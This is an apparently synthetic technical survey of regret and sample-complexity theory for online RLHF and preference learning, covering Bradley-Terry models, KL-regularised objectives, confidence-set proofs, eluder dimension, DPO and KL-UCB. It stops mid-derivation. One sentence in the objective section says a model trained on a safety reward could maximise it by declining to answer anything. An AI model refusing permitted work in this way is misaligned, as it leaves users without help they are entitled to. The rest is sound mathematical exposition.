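# Online alignment from true reward feedback: regret bounds and sample-efficient preference learning

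## The learning problem and how success is measured

Online alignment methods train a language model on feedback that arrives during training. The model answers a prompt, a person or a program judges the answer, the training algorithm adjusts the model, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model. Most of these methods belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that developers used to turn raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF's modern form to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better. Until then, a designer usually had to write down a numerical reward.

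Theorists treat online alignment as a statistical problem and assume that a function r*, the true reward, scores every response to every prompt. The training algorithm (the "learner") never sees r*, only noisy feedback generated from it. Its success is measured by how much reward it gives up while learning and how many labels it needs to produce a good model. Researchers disagree about how to keep both quantities small, particularly about whether the learner must seek out unfamiliar responses or can find good ones by ordinary sampling from the current model. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use the same name for different measures.

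### One round of the protocol

A policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt; here the policy is the language model. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on example answers.

In each round, a prompt x is drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the learner samples one or two responses. An oracle, the person or system that judges responses, returns feedback. The learner adds this feedback to its data, refits its estimate of the reward, and sets the policy for the next round. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single action. This makes the problem a "contextual bandit", in which the learner makes one choice per prompt and that choice doesn't affect which prompts come later. Each token can also be treated as a step, and the probability of a response is then the product of its token probabilities. The definitions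 below apply in both cases.

With reward feedback, the learner shows one response a and receives a noisy number whose mean is r*(x, a). Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. They have in mind the training of reasoning models, where a program can check an answer and return 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

With preference feedback, the learner shows two responses and finds out only which one was preferred. Annotators find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give this as the reason preference feedback is common. The learner must also choose where the second response comes from, a choice that does not arise with reward feedback. In the basic online protocol described in *Exploratory Preference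 Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), both responses come from the current policy. Wu and colleagues take one from the current policy and one from π_ref. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, take the second response from a separate policy, the "enhancer", whose only purpose is to make the comparison informative.

Developers do not retrain a large model after every label, so Xiong and colleagues also analyse a batch version, in which the learner collects many labels between updates. They cite the Claude and LLaMA 2 projects, where annotators received new models roughly once a week.

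### What a comparison reveals

To connect labels with rewards, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that response a beats response b as

P(a beats b) = σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the reward gap between two responses into a win probability. Two equally good responses each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. If rewards run from 0 to 1, even the best response loses to the worst in about 27% of comparisons, so a single label is weak evidence.

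The learner estimates the reward by maximum likelihood. It searches a class of candidate functions r for the one that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximising

Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the comparisons so far. With only two responses the answer has a simple form. If the better one has won 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99. If it has won five out of five, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, and no finite estimate is best. Theorists rule this out by assuming that rewards lie in a known range.

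A wider range of rewards makes learning harder. When two responses are far apart in reward, the better one wins nearly every time, so the labels hardly distinguish a large gap from a very large one. Xiong and colleagues prove a bound that includes this effect as a factor of (2 + e^B + e^(−B))², where B limits the size of the reward parameters. The factor is about 26 for B = 1 and about 490 for B = 3.

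The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the probability of every label unchanged, so no number of comparisons can detect the change. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so the learner cannot infer from comparisons that its answers to one prompt are all fine and its answers to another are all terrible. It can get this information from a correctness checker, because a run of zeros means that the model has not solved the problem, whereas comparing two equally wrong answers produces either label with probability one half.

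This ambiguity does not affect the choice of policy. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that adding a per-prompt constant to the reward changes neither the top-ranked response nor the optimal policy under the objective defined below, and so sets the average reward under π_ref to zero without loss of generality. The scale of the reward, unlike its zero point, affects the labels. For example, doubling every reward raises a 73% win rate to 88%.

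### The objective and its solution

A learner that maximised reward alone would end up with a policy that always gives the single highest-scoring response. Practitioners rarely want this. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, which a model could maximise by declining to answer anything. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation light, the KL-regularised objective is

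J(π) = E[r*(a)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation is over responses a from π, and KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π_ref. The weight β sets the price of moving. With many prompts, J averages this quantity over them.

J subtracts the penalty even though it uses the true reward, which has no errors, so staying near π_ref is part of what counts as success. People often justify the penalty as protection against errors in a learned reward model, which is a good reason to use it in practice but is not its role here.

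The best policy has a closed form:

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r*(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r*(a)/β).

It takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, and rescales so that they sum to 1. To see why this is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r*(a) = β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Put this into J, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

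J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same. So π* is the unique optimum, its value is β log Z, and the value of any other policy π is lower by exactly β KL(π‖π*). Much of the theory uses this identity. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the corresponding identity for problems with many steps, where the divergence is between distributions over whole trajectories.

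The formula also limits how far π* can be from π_ref. Wu and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π*(a)/π_ref(a) lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The optimal policy gives positive probability to exactly the same responses as π_ref.

### A two-response example

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference policy gives the good response with probability 0.001, and the weight β is 0.1. Xiong and colleagues used the same β in their experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

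The exponential factor for the good response is e^10, or about 22,026, and for the bad response it is 1. So

Z = 0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999 × 1 ≈ 23.03,

and π* gives the good response with probability 22.03/23.03 ≈ 0.957. The optimal value is 0.1 × log 23.03 ≈ 0.314. The reference policy pays no penalty and earns 0.001 in expected reward, so its value is 0.001.

| Probability of the good response | Expected reward | Penalty, β × KL | Value J | Shortfall from π* |
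| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 (π_ref) | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.276 | 0.224 | 0.090 |
| 0.957 (π*) | 0.957 | 0.643 | 0.314 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.004 |

The optimal value looks low for a policy that gives the good response about 96% of the time. It is low because the policy raises the probability of a rare response nearly a thousandfold, and the penalty for doing so cancels two thirds of the reward. A policy that always gives the good response has a value only 0.004 below that of π*.

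The optimal policy depends heavily on β. With β = 1 and everything else the same, even π*, the best policy under the objective, gives the good response with probability only 0.0027, and a learner that left the model unchanged would be almost optimal. A bound on J is therefore hard to interpret without knowing β.

### Regret and sample complexity

Regret adds up what the learner loses along the way. If π_t is the policy in round t, the regret after T rounds is

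Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed over t = 1 to T.

In the example, a learner that never moved from π_ref would lose 0.313 per round, or about 313 over a thousand rounds. If the learner improves, its regret grows more slowly than T. The standard rate without a KL penalty is √T. Adding the penalty can make regret logarithmic in T, although *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that the √T rate returns when the penalty is weak.

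Comparing those two rates requires caution because they usually refer to different values. One can also define regret by expected reward alone, against a policy that always gives the best response. By this measure, π_ref loses 0.999 per round in the example, and π*, which has zero regret under J by definition, loses 0.043 in every round because it gives the bad response about 4% of the time. A learner could therefore have logarithmic regret with the penalty and linear regret without it, using the same policies.

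Kang proposes a further measure, "temperature-zero regret", which ignores the policy's probabilities and evaluates only the response that the estimated reward ranks highest. This can be far easier to reduce to zero. If the learner estimates the reward gap in the example as 0.5 when it is really 1, it still ranks the two responses correctly, so its temperature-zero regret is zero. But the policy computed from that estimate gives the good response only about 13% of the time and falls 0.235 short of the optimal J. The appropriate measure depends on the use. The ranking matters if someone will use the reward model to pick the best of many candidate answers, but the probabilities matter too if users will get samples from the policy itself.

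Sample complexity is the number of labels the learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best value. It doesn't measure losses during training, so the learner may sample very bad responses as long as the policy it finally returns is good.

A regret bound implies a sample-complexity bound. Suppose the learner runs for T rounds and then returns a policy that picks one of π_1, …, π_T at random for each prompt. The average shortfall of this policy is Regret(T)/T, so the learner can stop once this ratio drops below ε. Regret of c√T therefore requires about c²/ε² labels. Regret of c log T requires about c/ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is the conversion Zhao and colleagues use. With c = 1 and ε = 0.01, the √T case requires 10,000 labels and the logarithmic case roughly 650. Low sample complexity does not imply low regret, because a learner may find a good policy quickly by deliberately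 sampling poor responses.

With preference feedback, each round shows two responses, and the definition of regret must specify whether both count. Wu and colleagues count only the loss of the learned policy, not that of the response from π_ref. Xiong and colleagues likewise ignore the enhancer's loss, and say that this gives them freedom in choosing the enhancer. In the example, if the second response always comes from π_ref and both responses count, the learner incurs a loss of 0.313 on the second response in every round, however well it has learned, so its regret is linear in T. Counting only one response seems reasonable when paid annotators read the pairs, but it is harder to defend when the readers are users who wanted an answer. Sample complexity avoids the issue because it counts labels and evaluates only the final policy.

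### Assumptions and settings

Realisability is the assumption that the class of functions the learner searches contains the true one. Zhao and colleagues assume that r* belongs to a known class of reward functions with values in [0, 1]. Xiong and colleagues assume that r* is linear in known features of the prompt and response. Methods that fit a policy directly need the class of policies to contain π*. If the assumption fails, more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong function. Under preference feedback, a more basic assumption is that a true reward exists, though Wu and colleagues also prove results without that assumption.

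Coverage describes how well the responses in the data, or from the sampling policy, represent those of the target policy. A common measure is the largest ratio, over all responses, of the target policy's probability to the sampling policy's. In the example, π* gives the good response 957 times as often as π_ref does, so data from π_ref cover π* poorly. When rewards lie in [0, 1], π*/π_ref cannot exceed e^(1/β), but this bound is large when β is small. Some theorems need the data to cover only the optimal policy, while others need them to cover every policy the learner might consider, which is a much stronger requirement. Xiong and colleagues use a slightly different notion for comparisons, asking whether the data cover the difference between π* and a reference policy, because comparison labels provide information only about differences.

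In offline alignment the learner has only a fixed dataset, while in online alignment it can query the oracle for new labels as it learns. An offline method can still generate new text. For example, a common recipe fits a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons and then trains the policy on fresh responses scored by that model. Xiong and colleagues class this as offline because the policy never receives true reward feedback on the new responses. Some projects combine the two approaches. According to Xiong and colleagues, the LLaMA 2 developers started with 1.5 million existing comparisons, kept using them throughout, and collected about 1.4 million new ones.

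Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It relies on the rearranged formula from earlier, in which the reward equals β log(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) plus a constant, β log Z. The constant is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The learner can therefore put a candidate policy π straight into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and minimise

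−Σ log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

Fitting the policy this way is the same as fitting a reward and then computing its optimal policy, if the optimisation is exact and the policy and reward classes match. Kang notes that this holds both online and offline. In the online version Xie and colleagues describe, the learner minimises this loss on all the comparisons so far, samples two responses from the resulting policy, gets a label for the pair, and repeats.

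## Regret bounds from comparisons without a KL penalty

The first regret bounds for learning from comparisons did not include a KL penalty. The objective was expected reward alone, so π_ref had no role in it. Most of the algorithms would need far too much computation to run on a language model, but much of the later theory, with and without the penalty, uses variations of the same proof.

The simplest setting is the dueling bandit, which Yue and colleagues studied in a 2012 paper. The learner has a fixed set of options, called arms. In each round it picks two and sees which one wins. Regret usually measures how far both arms fall short of the best one. To stop incurring regret, the learner eventually has to play the best arm against itself, a comparison that provides no information.

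If the arms' rewards are unrelated, the learner has to try every arm, which is infeasible when the arms are all the texts a language model could write. Some structure has to connect the rewards of different responses. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) assume in *Dueling RL* that the reward is linear, r*(a) = ⟨θ*, φ(a)⟩, where φ(a) is a known list of d numbers describing the response and θ* is an unknown list of d weights. They work with trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. In text generation, the trajectory is the response, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

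### The confidence-set proof

Suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and feature vectors have length at most 1. Let z be the difference between the feature vectors of the two items compared. A policy's feature vector is the average over its responses.

In each round the learner first fits θ̂ to the labels so far by maximum likelihood, with a small penalty on large weights. It also keeps a record of what it has compared, in the matrix

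V = λI + Σ z zᵀ,

where λ is a positive constant. V is large in directions that many comparisons have tested and small in directions that few have.

The second step is a confidence set. With high probability, and in every round at once, the true weights satisfy

‖θ* − θ̂‖_V ≤ γ, where ‖v‖_V = √(vᵀVv).

This describes an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in well-tested directions. Its radius γ is about κ√d, ignoring logarithms. The constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible reward gaps, so it measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. It is about 5 when the largest possible gap is 1, 150 when it is 5, and 22,000 when it is 10. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the learner's estimate of the reward gap between two policies is off by at most γu, where u = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is the uncertainty of that pair.

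To choose which policies to compare, the learner first discards every policy that, according to θ̂, is worse than some other policy by more than γu, where u is the uncertainty of the pair. This rule is mildly optimistic, because it keeps any policy that could still be good given the data. The optimal policy π* always remains, because its true advantage over any rival is at least zero, so its estimated disadvantage can't exceed γu. From the remaining policies, the learner picks the pair π₁ and π₂ with the largest uncertainty, denoted u_t.

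Let u be the uncertainty of the pair (π*, π₁). Since π₁ survived, π* beats it by at most γu according to the estimate, and the estimate is off by at most another γu, so π₁ falls short of π* by at most 2γu. Since π* was also available and the learner chose the most uncertain pair, u is at most u_t. The same argument applies to π₂, so the round's regret, which is the average loss of the two policies, is at most 2γu_t.

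The last step adds up the rounds. Each comparison multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + u_t², and with bounded features the determinant can't grow faster than roughly (T/d)^d. This limits the sum of squared uncertainties to 2d log(1 + T/d). A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz gives

Regret(T) ≤ 2γ Σ u_t ≤ 2γ √(T Σ u_t²) ≤ 2γ √(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

One factor of √d comes from γ and another from the sum, so the regret is about κd√T.

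A small example shows why the uncertainties add up so slowly. Suppose a learner with λ = 1 makes 100 comparisons along each of ten independent directions. The nth comparison in a direction has u² = 1/n, so over the thousand rounds the squares sum to about 52 and the uncertainties sum to about 186. The uncertainties would sum to 1,000 if the learner gained nothing from its data.

The learner observes labels for sampled responses, but regret depends on averages over each policy's responses. Pacchiano and colleagues connect the two by showing that the matrix built from samples and the one built from averages agree up to a constant factor and a logarithmic term. Their bound is close to the best possible in d and T, since any algorithm for linear bandits has regret of at least order d√T on some problem. When the learner does not know how actions change the state, the bound also includes terms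 that grow with the number of states and actions. Text generation avoids these terms because the next state is the old text with a token added.

The factor κ matters in practice. With ten features and reward gaps of at most 1, the bound κd√T is weaker than the trivial bound T for about the first 2,600 rounds. If rewards span a range of 5, it is weaker for about 90,000 rounds. κ also explains the factor (2 + e^B + e^(−B))² in the bound of Xiong and colleagues, because κ equals 2 + e^B + e^(−B) and converting regret into a number of labels squares it.

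### The eluder dimension

Neural networks are not linear in known features, so d needs a replacement. The usual one is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. Fix a class of functions and a tolerance ε. A new input x is ε-independent of earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if the class contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on the earlier inputs,

√(Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε,

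and yet differ by at least ε at x. Feedback on the earlier inputs leaves both functions plausible, so x can still surprise the learner. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it, for some single ε′ ≥ ε. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, describe it as the number of worst-case mistakes needed to identify an unknown function in the class.

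For linear functions, the eluder dimension equals d up to a logarithm, but it is about N when exactly one of N responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. In that case, seeing that the first hundred responses have reward 0 reveals almost nothing about the next, so a learner may have to try nearly all of them. In the proof, the eluder dimension limits the number of rounds with large uncertainty, as the determinant does in the linear case.

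Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, extend the argument to general function classes. They drop the reward function and estimate the win probability for each pair of trajectories by least squares. The uncertainty for a pair is the largest disagreement about it between any two functions that still fit the data. The learner again keeps the policies that no other policy clearly beats, and compares the two remaining policies with the largest expected uncertainty. Besides realisability, they assume that some policy wins at least half the time against every other, and they measure regret in lost win probability instead of lost reward. This change matters little when rewards are small, since Pacchiano and colleagues show that the two kinds of regret agree up to a constant factor if features and weights have length at most 1.

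The preference term in Chen, Zhong and colleagues' bound is √(d_T T log N), where d_T is the eluder dimension of the class of win-probability functions and N is its covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate the class closely. In the linear case, d_T and log N are both about d, which gives d√T again. Their lower bound matches this in d and T but leaves a gap of √H in the term for unknown transitions, where H is the number of steps in a trajectory.

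The relevance of this result to language models depends on whether d_T is small, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. When a curve such as the logistic function turns linear scores into probabilities, their bound on the eluder dimension grows with the square of the ratio between the curve's steepest and shallowest slopes. For the logistic function, the squared ratio is under 2 for score gaps of up to 1, but about 1,400 for gaps of up to 5. Without further assumptions, there is no reason to expect the worst-case number of surprises to be small for a large neural network.

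### Which algorithms can be computed

The proof requires the learner to list the surviving policies and search them for the most uncertain pair. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, point out that neither step is practical even in a tabular problem, where every state and action can be listed. The number of policies can be exponential in the number of states. Planning algorithms usually avoid listing every policy by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and picks the best action at each state. But the uncertainty of a pair of policies is not a sum of contributions from each step, so dynamic programming doesn't apply. Chen, Zhong and colleagues also call their algorithm computationally inefficient.

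Wu and Sun replace the search with random noise. They assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features of each state and action, and a trajectory's reward is the sum over its steps. In each round, the learner fits the reward weights by maximum likelihood and adds Gaussian noise, with more noise in directions it has tested less. It adds similar noise to its estimates of future value. The noisy reward is still a sum over steps, so the learner can plan by ordinary dynamic programming. It then follows the resulting policy, which sometimes tries an unfamiliar action because the noise raises its estimated value. With finitely many actions and Bradley-Terry labels, every step of the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

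The second trajectory in each comparison comes from the previous round's policy. If both came from the current policy, they would become nearly identical as that policy grew more deterministic, and the label would provide little information. Researchers have since studied how to choose informative pairs for language models as a separate problem.

The learner can also skip some queries, which helps because human labels are expensive. According to Wu and Sun, InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, used only about 30,000 instances of human feedback. To decide whether to query, the learner draws pairs of reward functions from its noise distribution and measures how much they disagree about the difference in reward between the two trajectories. It asks for a label only if the average disagreement exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is T^(−b), with b between 0 and 1/2, regret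 grows as T^(1−b) and the number of queries as T^(2b). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, b = 1/2 gives regret of about 1,000 and a query in every round, while b = 1/4 gives regret of about 32,000 and only 1,000 queries. A lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues, for the simpler case of contextual dueling bandits, shows that no algorithm can improve how this tradeoff between regret and queries scales with T.

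For function classes beyond linear ones, Wu and Sun propose posterior sampling, also known as Thompson sampling. The learner starts with a prior over reward functions and transition rules and updates it with each label. It then draws one reward function and one transition rule from the posterior and follows the policy that would be optimal if both were true. Their guarantee averages over problems drawn from the prior, so it is weaker than a worst-case bound. The method is also practical only if computing the posterior is.

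| Algorithm | Main assumption | Regret from learning the reward | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Reward linear in features of the whole trajectory | κd√T | No efficient method known |
| Chen, Zhong and colleagues | Win probabilities in a class of eluder dimension d_T | √(d_T T log N) | No efficient method known |
| Wu and Sun, added noise | Linear MDP | d³H^(5/2)√T, times a factor of about √κ (includes the cost of unknown transitions) | Polynomial time |
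| Wu and Sun, posterior sampling | Known prior, small eluder dimension | κ × eluder dimension × √(T log N), on average over the prior | Requires sampling from a posterior |

The noise-based algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its regret bound is weaker. The bound has d³ where the confidence-set bound has d, plus a term that is constant in T and contains d^(17/2). With d = 10, that term alone is over 300 million, so the bound guarantees nothing when T is smaller than that. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H is probably loose. The algorithm also doesn't carry over directly to the setting where a whole response is a single action, because the learner would then have to find the best action among all possible texts.

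### Comparisons and numerical rewards

A learner that sees numerical rewards can always generate comparisons from them, so comparisons can't be more informative than rewards. Wang and colleagues ask how much a learner loses by seeing only comparisons, and show that, under fairly broad conditions, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn from them with little change.

The method puts an interface between the algorithm and the human. At the start, the interface generates one trajectory τ₀ and keeps it as a fixed baseline. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface checks the difference r(τ) − r(τ₀) under all the reward functions that still fit its data. If the difference is nearly the same for all of them, the interface returns it without querying the human. Otherwise, the human compares τ with τ₀ many times, and the interface converts the fraction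 of comparisons that τ wins into a reward gap by inverting the logistic function. Not knowing r(τ₀) is harmless because it shifts every trajectory's reward by the same constant.

The eluder dimension limits how often the interface has to consult the human. The algorithm needs no more trajectories than it would with numerical rewards, and it needs about κ²d²/g² comparisons, where d is now the eluder dimension of the reward class (with a constant offset allowed) and g is the size of reward error that the algorithm can tolerate. This result bounds sample complexity, not regret. It suits language models in one respect, since generating text is much cheaper than paying someone to judge it.

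The main drawback is the number of repeated comparisons. If the true gap is 1, an estimate from 100 comparisons has a standard error of 0.23, and reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 2,000 comparisons. If the true gap is 5, the same precision takes about 60,000, because τ wins almost every time. A fixed baseline therefore becomes less useful as the policy improves. Wang and colleagues also give a version that makes a single comparison with τ₀ per round and uses the labels directly to build a confidence set. It has √T regret, counting only the new policy's loss. Its number of comparisons grows linearly with the eluder dimension of the rewards, whereas the number for the interface with the same base algorithm grows with the cube of that dimension.

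The conversion relies on knowing the curve that links reward gaps to win probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify if the learner doesn't know this curve, or if the curve is flat. An evaluator who always prefers the better trajectory has a flat curve, so perfectly reliable labels can be worse than noisy ones. Suppose one action always leads to outcome B, and another leads to A or C with equal probability. The evaluator always prefers A to B and B to C. The first action is better if the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the second is better if they are 1, 0.1 and 0, but the labels are the same in both cases. Noisy labels would reveal the sizes of the gaps. The learner doesn't need those sizes if it can choose A directly, as a language model without a KL penalty can. With the penalty, the optimal probabilities depend on the sizes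 of the gaps, so perfectly reliable labels are again not enough.

So the answer to the question in the paper's title is a qualified no. Learning from comparisons worsens the bound by a factor that depends on κ. This factor is modest if rewards have a narrow range, but it grows exponentially with the range.

### Feedback at the end of an episode

A comparison of two responses also gives no feedback on individual steps, and neither does a correctness checker that returns a single 0 or 1 for a finished proof. Chen, Zhong and colleagues connect the two kinds of feedback by running two policies, collecting a 0 or 1 for each, and declaring the one with the higher score the winner, with a coin toss to break ties. The first policy then wins with probability (p₁ − p₂ + 1)/2, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons of this kind can therefore learn from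 end-of-episode scores.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how much harder learning becomes without step-by-step rewards. Their positive result is that about C·d·H³/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy. Here d measures the size of the function classes, and C is the coverability, which is the best coverage that any single sampling distribution could achieve against every policy in the learner's class. This number of episodes is only about H times the known bound with step-by-step rewards. The same rate holds for comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, up to a factor that depends on the steepness of the model's curve.

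The algorithm chooses a reward function and a value function together, favouring pairs that fit the data and predict high reward from the starting state. Fitting the reward first and then exploring with that fixed estimate can fail because the learner's policy may never generate the data that would correct the estimate. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough.

The joint optimisation is hard to compute in general, but it becomes simpler when transitions are deterministic, as they are in text generation. The reward of each step then equals the value of the action taken minus the value of the state it leads to, so the learner can fit a value function directly to the final scores without a separate reward model. This adds a factor of H to the bound. C is a larger concern for language models. If the class contains every possible policy, no distribution can cover all of them well, and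 C is as large as the number of possible responses. C is small only if the policies in the class put most of their probability on much the same text.

Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct a problem that is much harder when the learner sees only the total reward. It has two steps, known transitions, and rewards that are a fixed nonlinear function of a linear score with d features. If the learner sees a reward after each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy. If it sees only the total, every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d, even to come within 0.1. The proof shows that learning from the total is as hard as a known bandit problem in which the reward is zero except in a small region around an unknown direction. The learner gets no useful feedback until it samples from that region, and the number of possible regions grows exponentially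 with d. A reward class can thus have a small eluder dimension for single steps and a very large one for their total. Linear rewards avoid this because a sum of linear functions is also linear.

In *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (preference-based reinforcement learning; ICML 2026), Mao, Fan and colleagues prove a √T regret bound for general function classes that handles both comparisons and end-of-episode feedback. The bound replaces the ordinary eluder dimension with a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension, which accounts both for feedback that covers a whole trajectory and for feedback that is only comparative. For linear MDPs this dimension is of order dH, and the regret is about dH√T times the larger of H^(3/2) and a problem-dependent constant. When H^(3/2) is the larger, the regret is about dH^(5/2)√T, which has the same power of H as Wu and Sun's bound and d in place of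 d³, provided that the two papers scale rewards alike. Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from numerical rewards. The exponential example limits this conclusion, because for some nonlinear reward classes the new dimension must be exponentially large, which makes the √T bound too large to be useful at any realistic T.

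## Why a KL penalty can reduce regret from √T to log T

In the confidence-set proof, each round's regret is proportional to the learner's uncertainty about the policies it compares, and these uncertainties shrink so slowly that their sum grows as √T. With a KL penalty of coefficient β, once the reward estimate is accurate to within about β, each round's regret is proportional to the square of the estimation error, and the squares sum to only about log T.

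### From reward error to lost value

Any policy π falls short of the optimal value by β KL(π‖π*). Suppose the learner has an estimate r̂ with error f(a) = r̂(a) − r*(a), and uses the policy π̂ that would be optimal if r̂ were the true reward. Both π̂ and π* are exponential reweightings of π_ref, so π̂(a) is proportional to π*(a) exp(f(a)/β). Putting this into the KL divergence gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[f] − β log E_π*[exp(f/β)].

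When f is small compared with β, the first-order parts of the two terms cancel and the loss is approximately Var(f)/(2β), where the variance is over responses from π*. The loss depends on the variance of f because adding a constant to every reward leaves the policy unchanged. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound that holds without approximation. If no error exceeds β/2, the loss is at most 3/(4β) times the variance of f under π̂.

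The cancellation happens because a small error in r̂ moves the policy only slightly away from π*, and this move barely reduces J because J is flat at its maximum. Without the penalty, a small error can make the learner switch entirely from the best response to a worse one.

Suppose two responses are equally good, π_ref gives each probability 0.5, and β = 0.1. The learner wrongly believes that one is better.

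| Error in the estimated gap | Probability of the overrated response | Loss with the penalty | Largest possible loss without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.0111 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.622 | 0.0030 | 0.05 |
| 0.025 | 0.562 | 0.0008 | 0.025 |

Halving the error cuts the penalised loss by a factor of 3.7 the first time and 3.9 the second. In the last column, the pair's true gap is just under the error, so the learner picks the wrong response. It loses the whole gap, and this loss only halves when the error halves.

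The approximation fails when errors are much larger than β. In the earlier example with a rare good response, estimating the gap as 0.5 when it was 1 led to a regret of 0.235, whereas Var(f)/(2β) gives 0.052.

After t rounds, an estimate with d unknown parameters typically has a squared error of about d/t if the data cover the responses that matter. The sum of d/t over T rounds is about d log T, while the sum of √(d/t) is about 2√(dT). For d = 10 and a million rounds, these sums are about 144 and 6,300. Dividing the first sum by 2β gives 720 when β = 0.1 but 72,000 when β = 0.001, so the squared-error calculation is useful only if β is not too small.

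### KL-UCB

The proviso about coverage is the hard part of the proof. Zhao and colleagues dealt with it in 2025 through an algorithm called KL-UCB, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. It uses reward feedback, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy, and observe its noisy reward.
2. Fit r̂ to all the rewards so far by least squares.
3. Compute a bonus b(x, a) for every response. It is large if two reward functions that both fit the past data still disagree about that response, and it never exceeds 1.
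4. Set the next policy proportional to π_ref(a) exp((r̂(a) + b(a))/β).

The bonus b is large enough that, with high probability, r̂ + b is at least r* for every response in every round. The algorithm is called optimistic because these estimates do not fall below the true rewards.

To see why this matters, write g = r̂ + b − r* for the error of the optimistic reward. By the mean value theorem, the round's loss is at most 1/β times the average of g² under some intermediate policy, which is the optimal policy for r* + λg with λ between 0 and 1. The learner never sampled from that policy, so its data might say little about the errors there. But g is never negative, and raising λ shifts probability towards responses with larger g. The average of g² therefore rises with λ and is largest at λ = 1, where the intermediate policy is the one that the learner actually used to collect data. This gives

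loss in round t ≤ (1/β) E[g²] ≤ (4/β) E[b²],

with both averages taken under the sampling policy π_t. The second inequality holds because g is at most 2b.

The first inequality can fail for a learner that underrates responses. In the rare-response example, suppose the learner estimates both rewards as 0. Its policy is then π_ref, which gives the good response with probability 0.001. The learner's error is large only on this response, which it rarely samples, so the average squared error under its policy is 0.001. Dividing by β gives 0.01, but the true loss is 0.313.

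An optimistic learner starts by assuming that both rewards are 1. Its first policy is also π_ref, so nearly all its early samples are bad responses. Each one lowers the bad response's optimistic reward, while the good response's stays near 1. With the standard bonus for a two-armed bandit, a horizon of a million rounds and a 5% chance of failure, the bad response's optimistic reward falls to 0.3 after about 390 samples, and the policy then gives the good response 52% of the time.

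What remains is to add up the squared bonuses. The √T in the confidence-set proof came from converting squared uncertainties into plain ones, a step that KL-UCB doesn't need. The resulting bound is

Regret(T) ≤ c (d/β) log(N T/δ),

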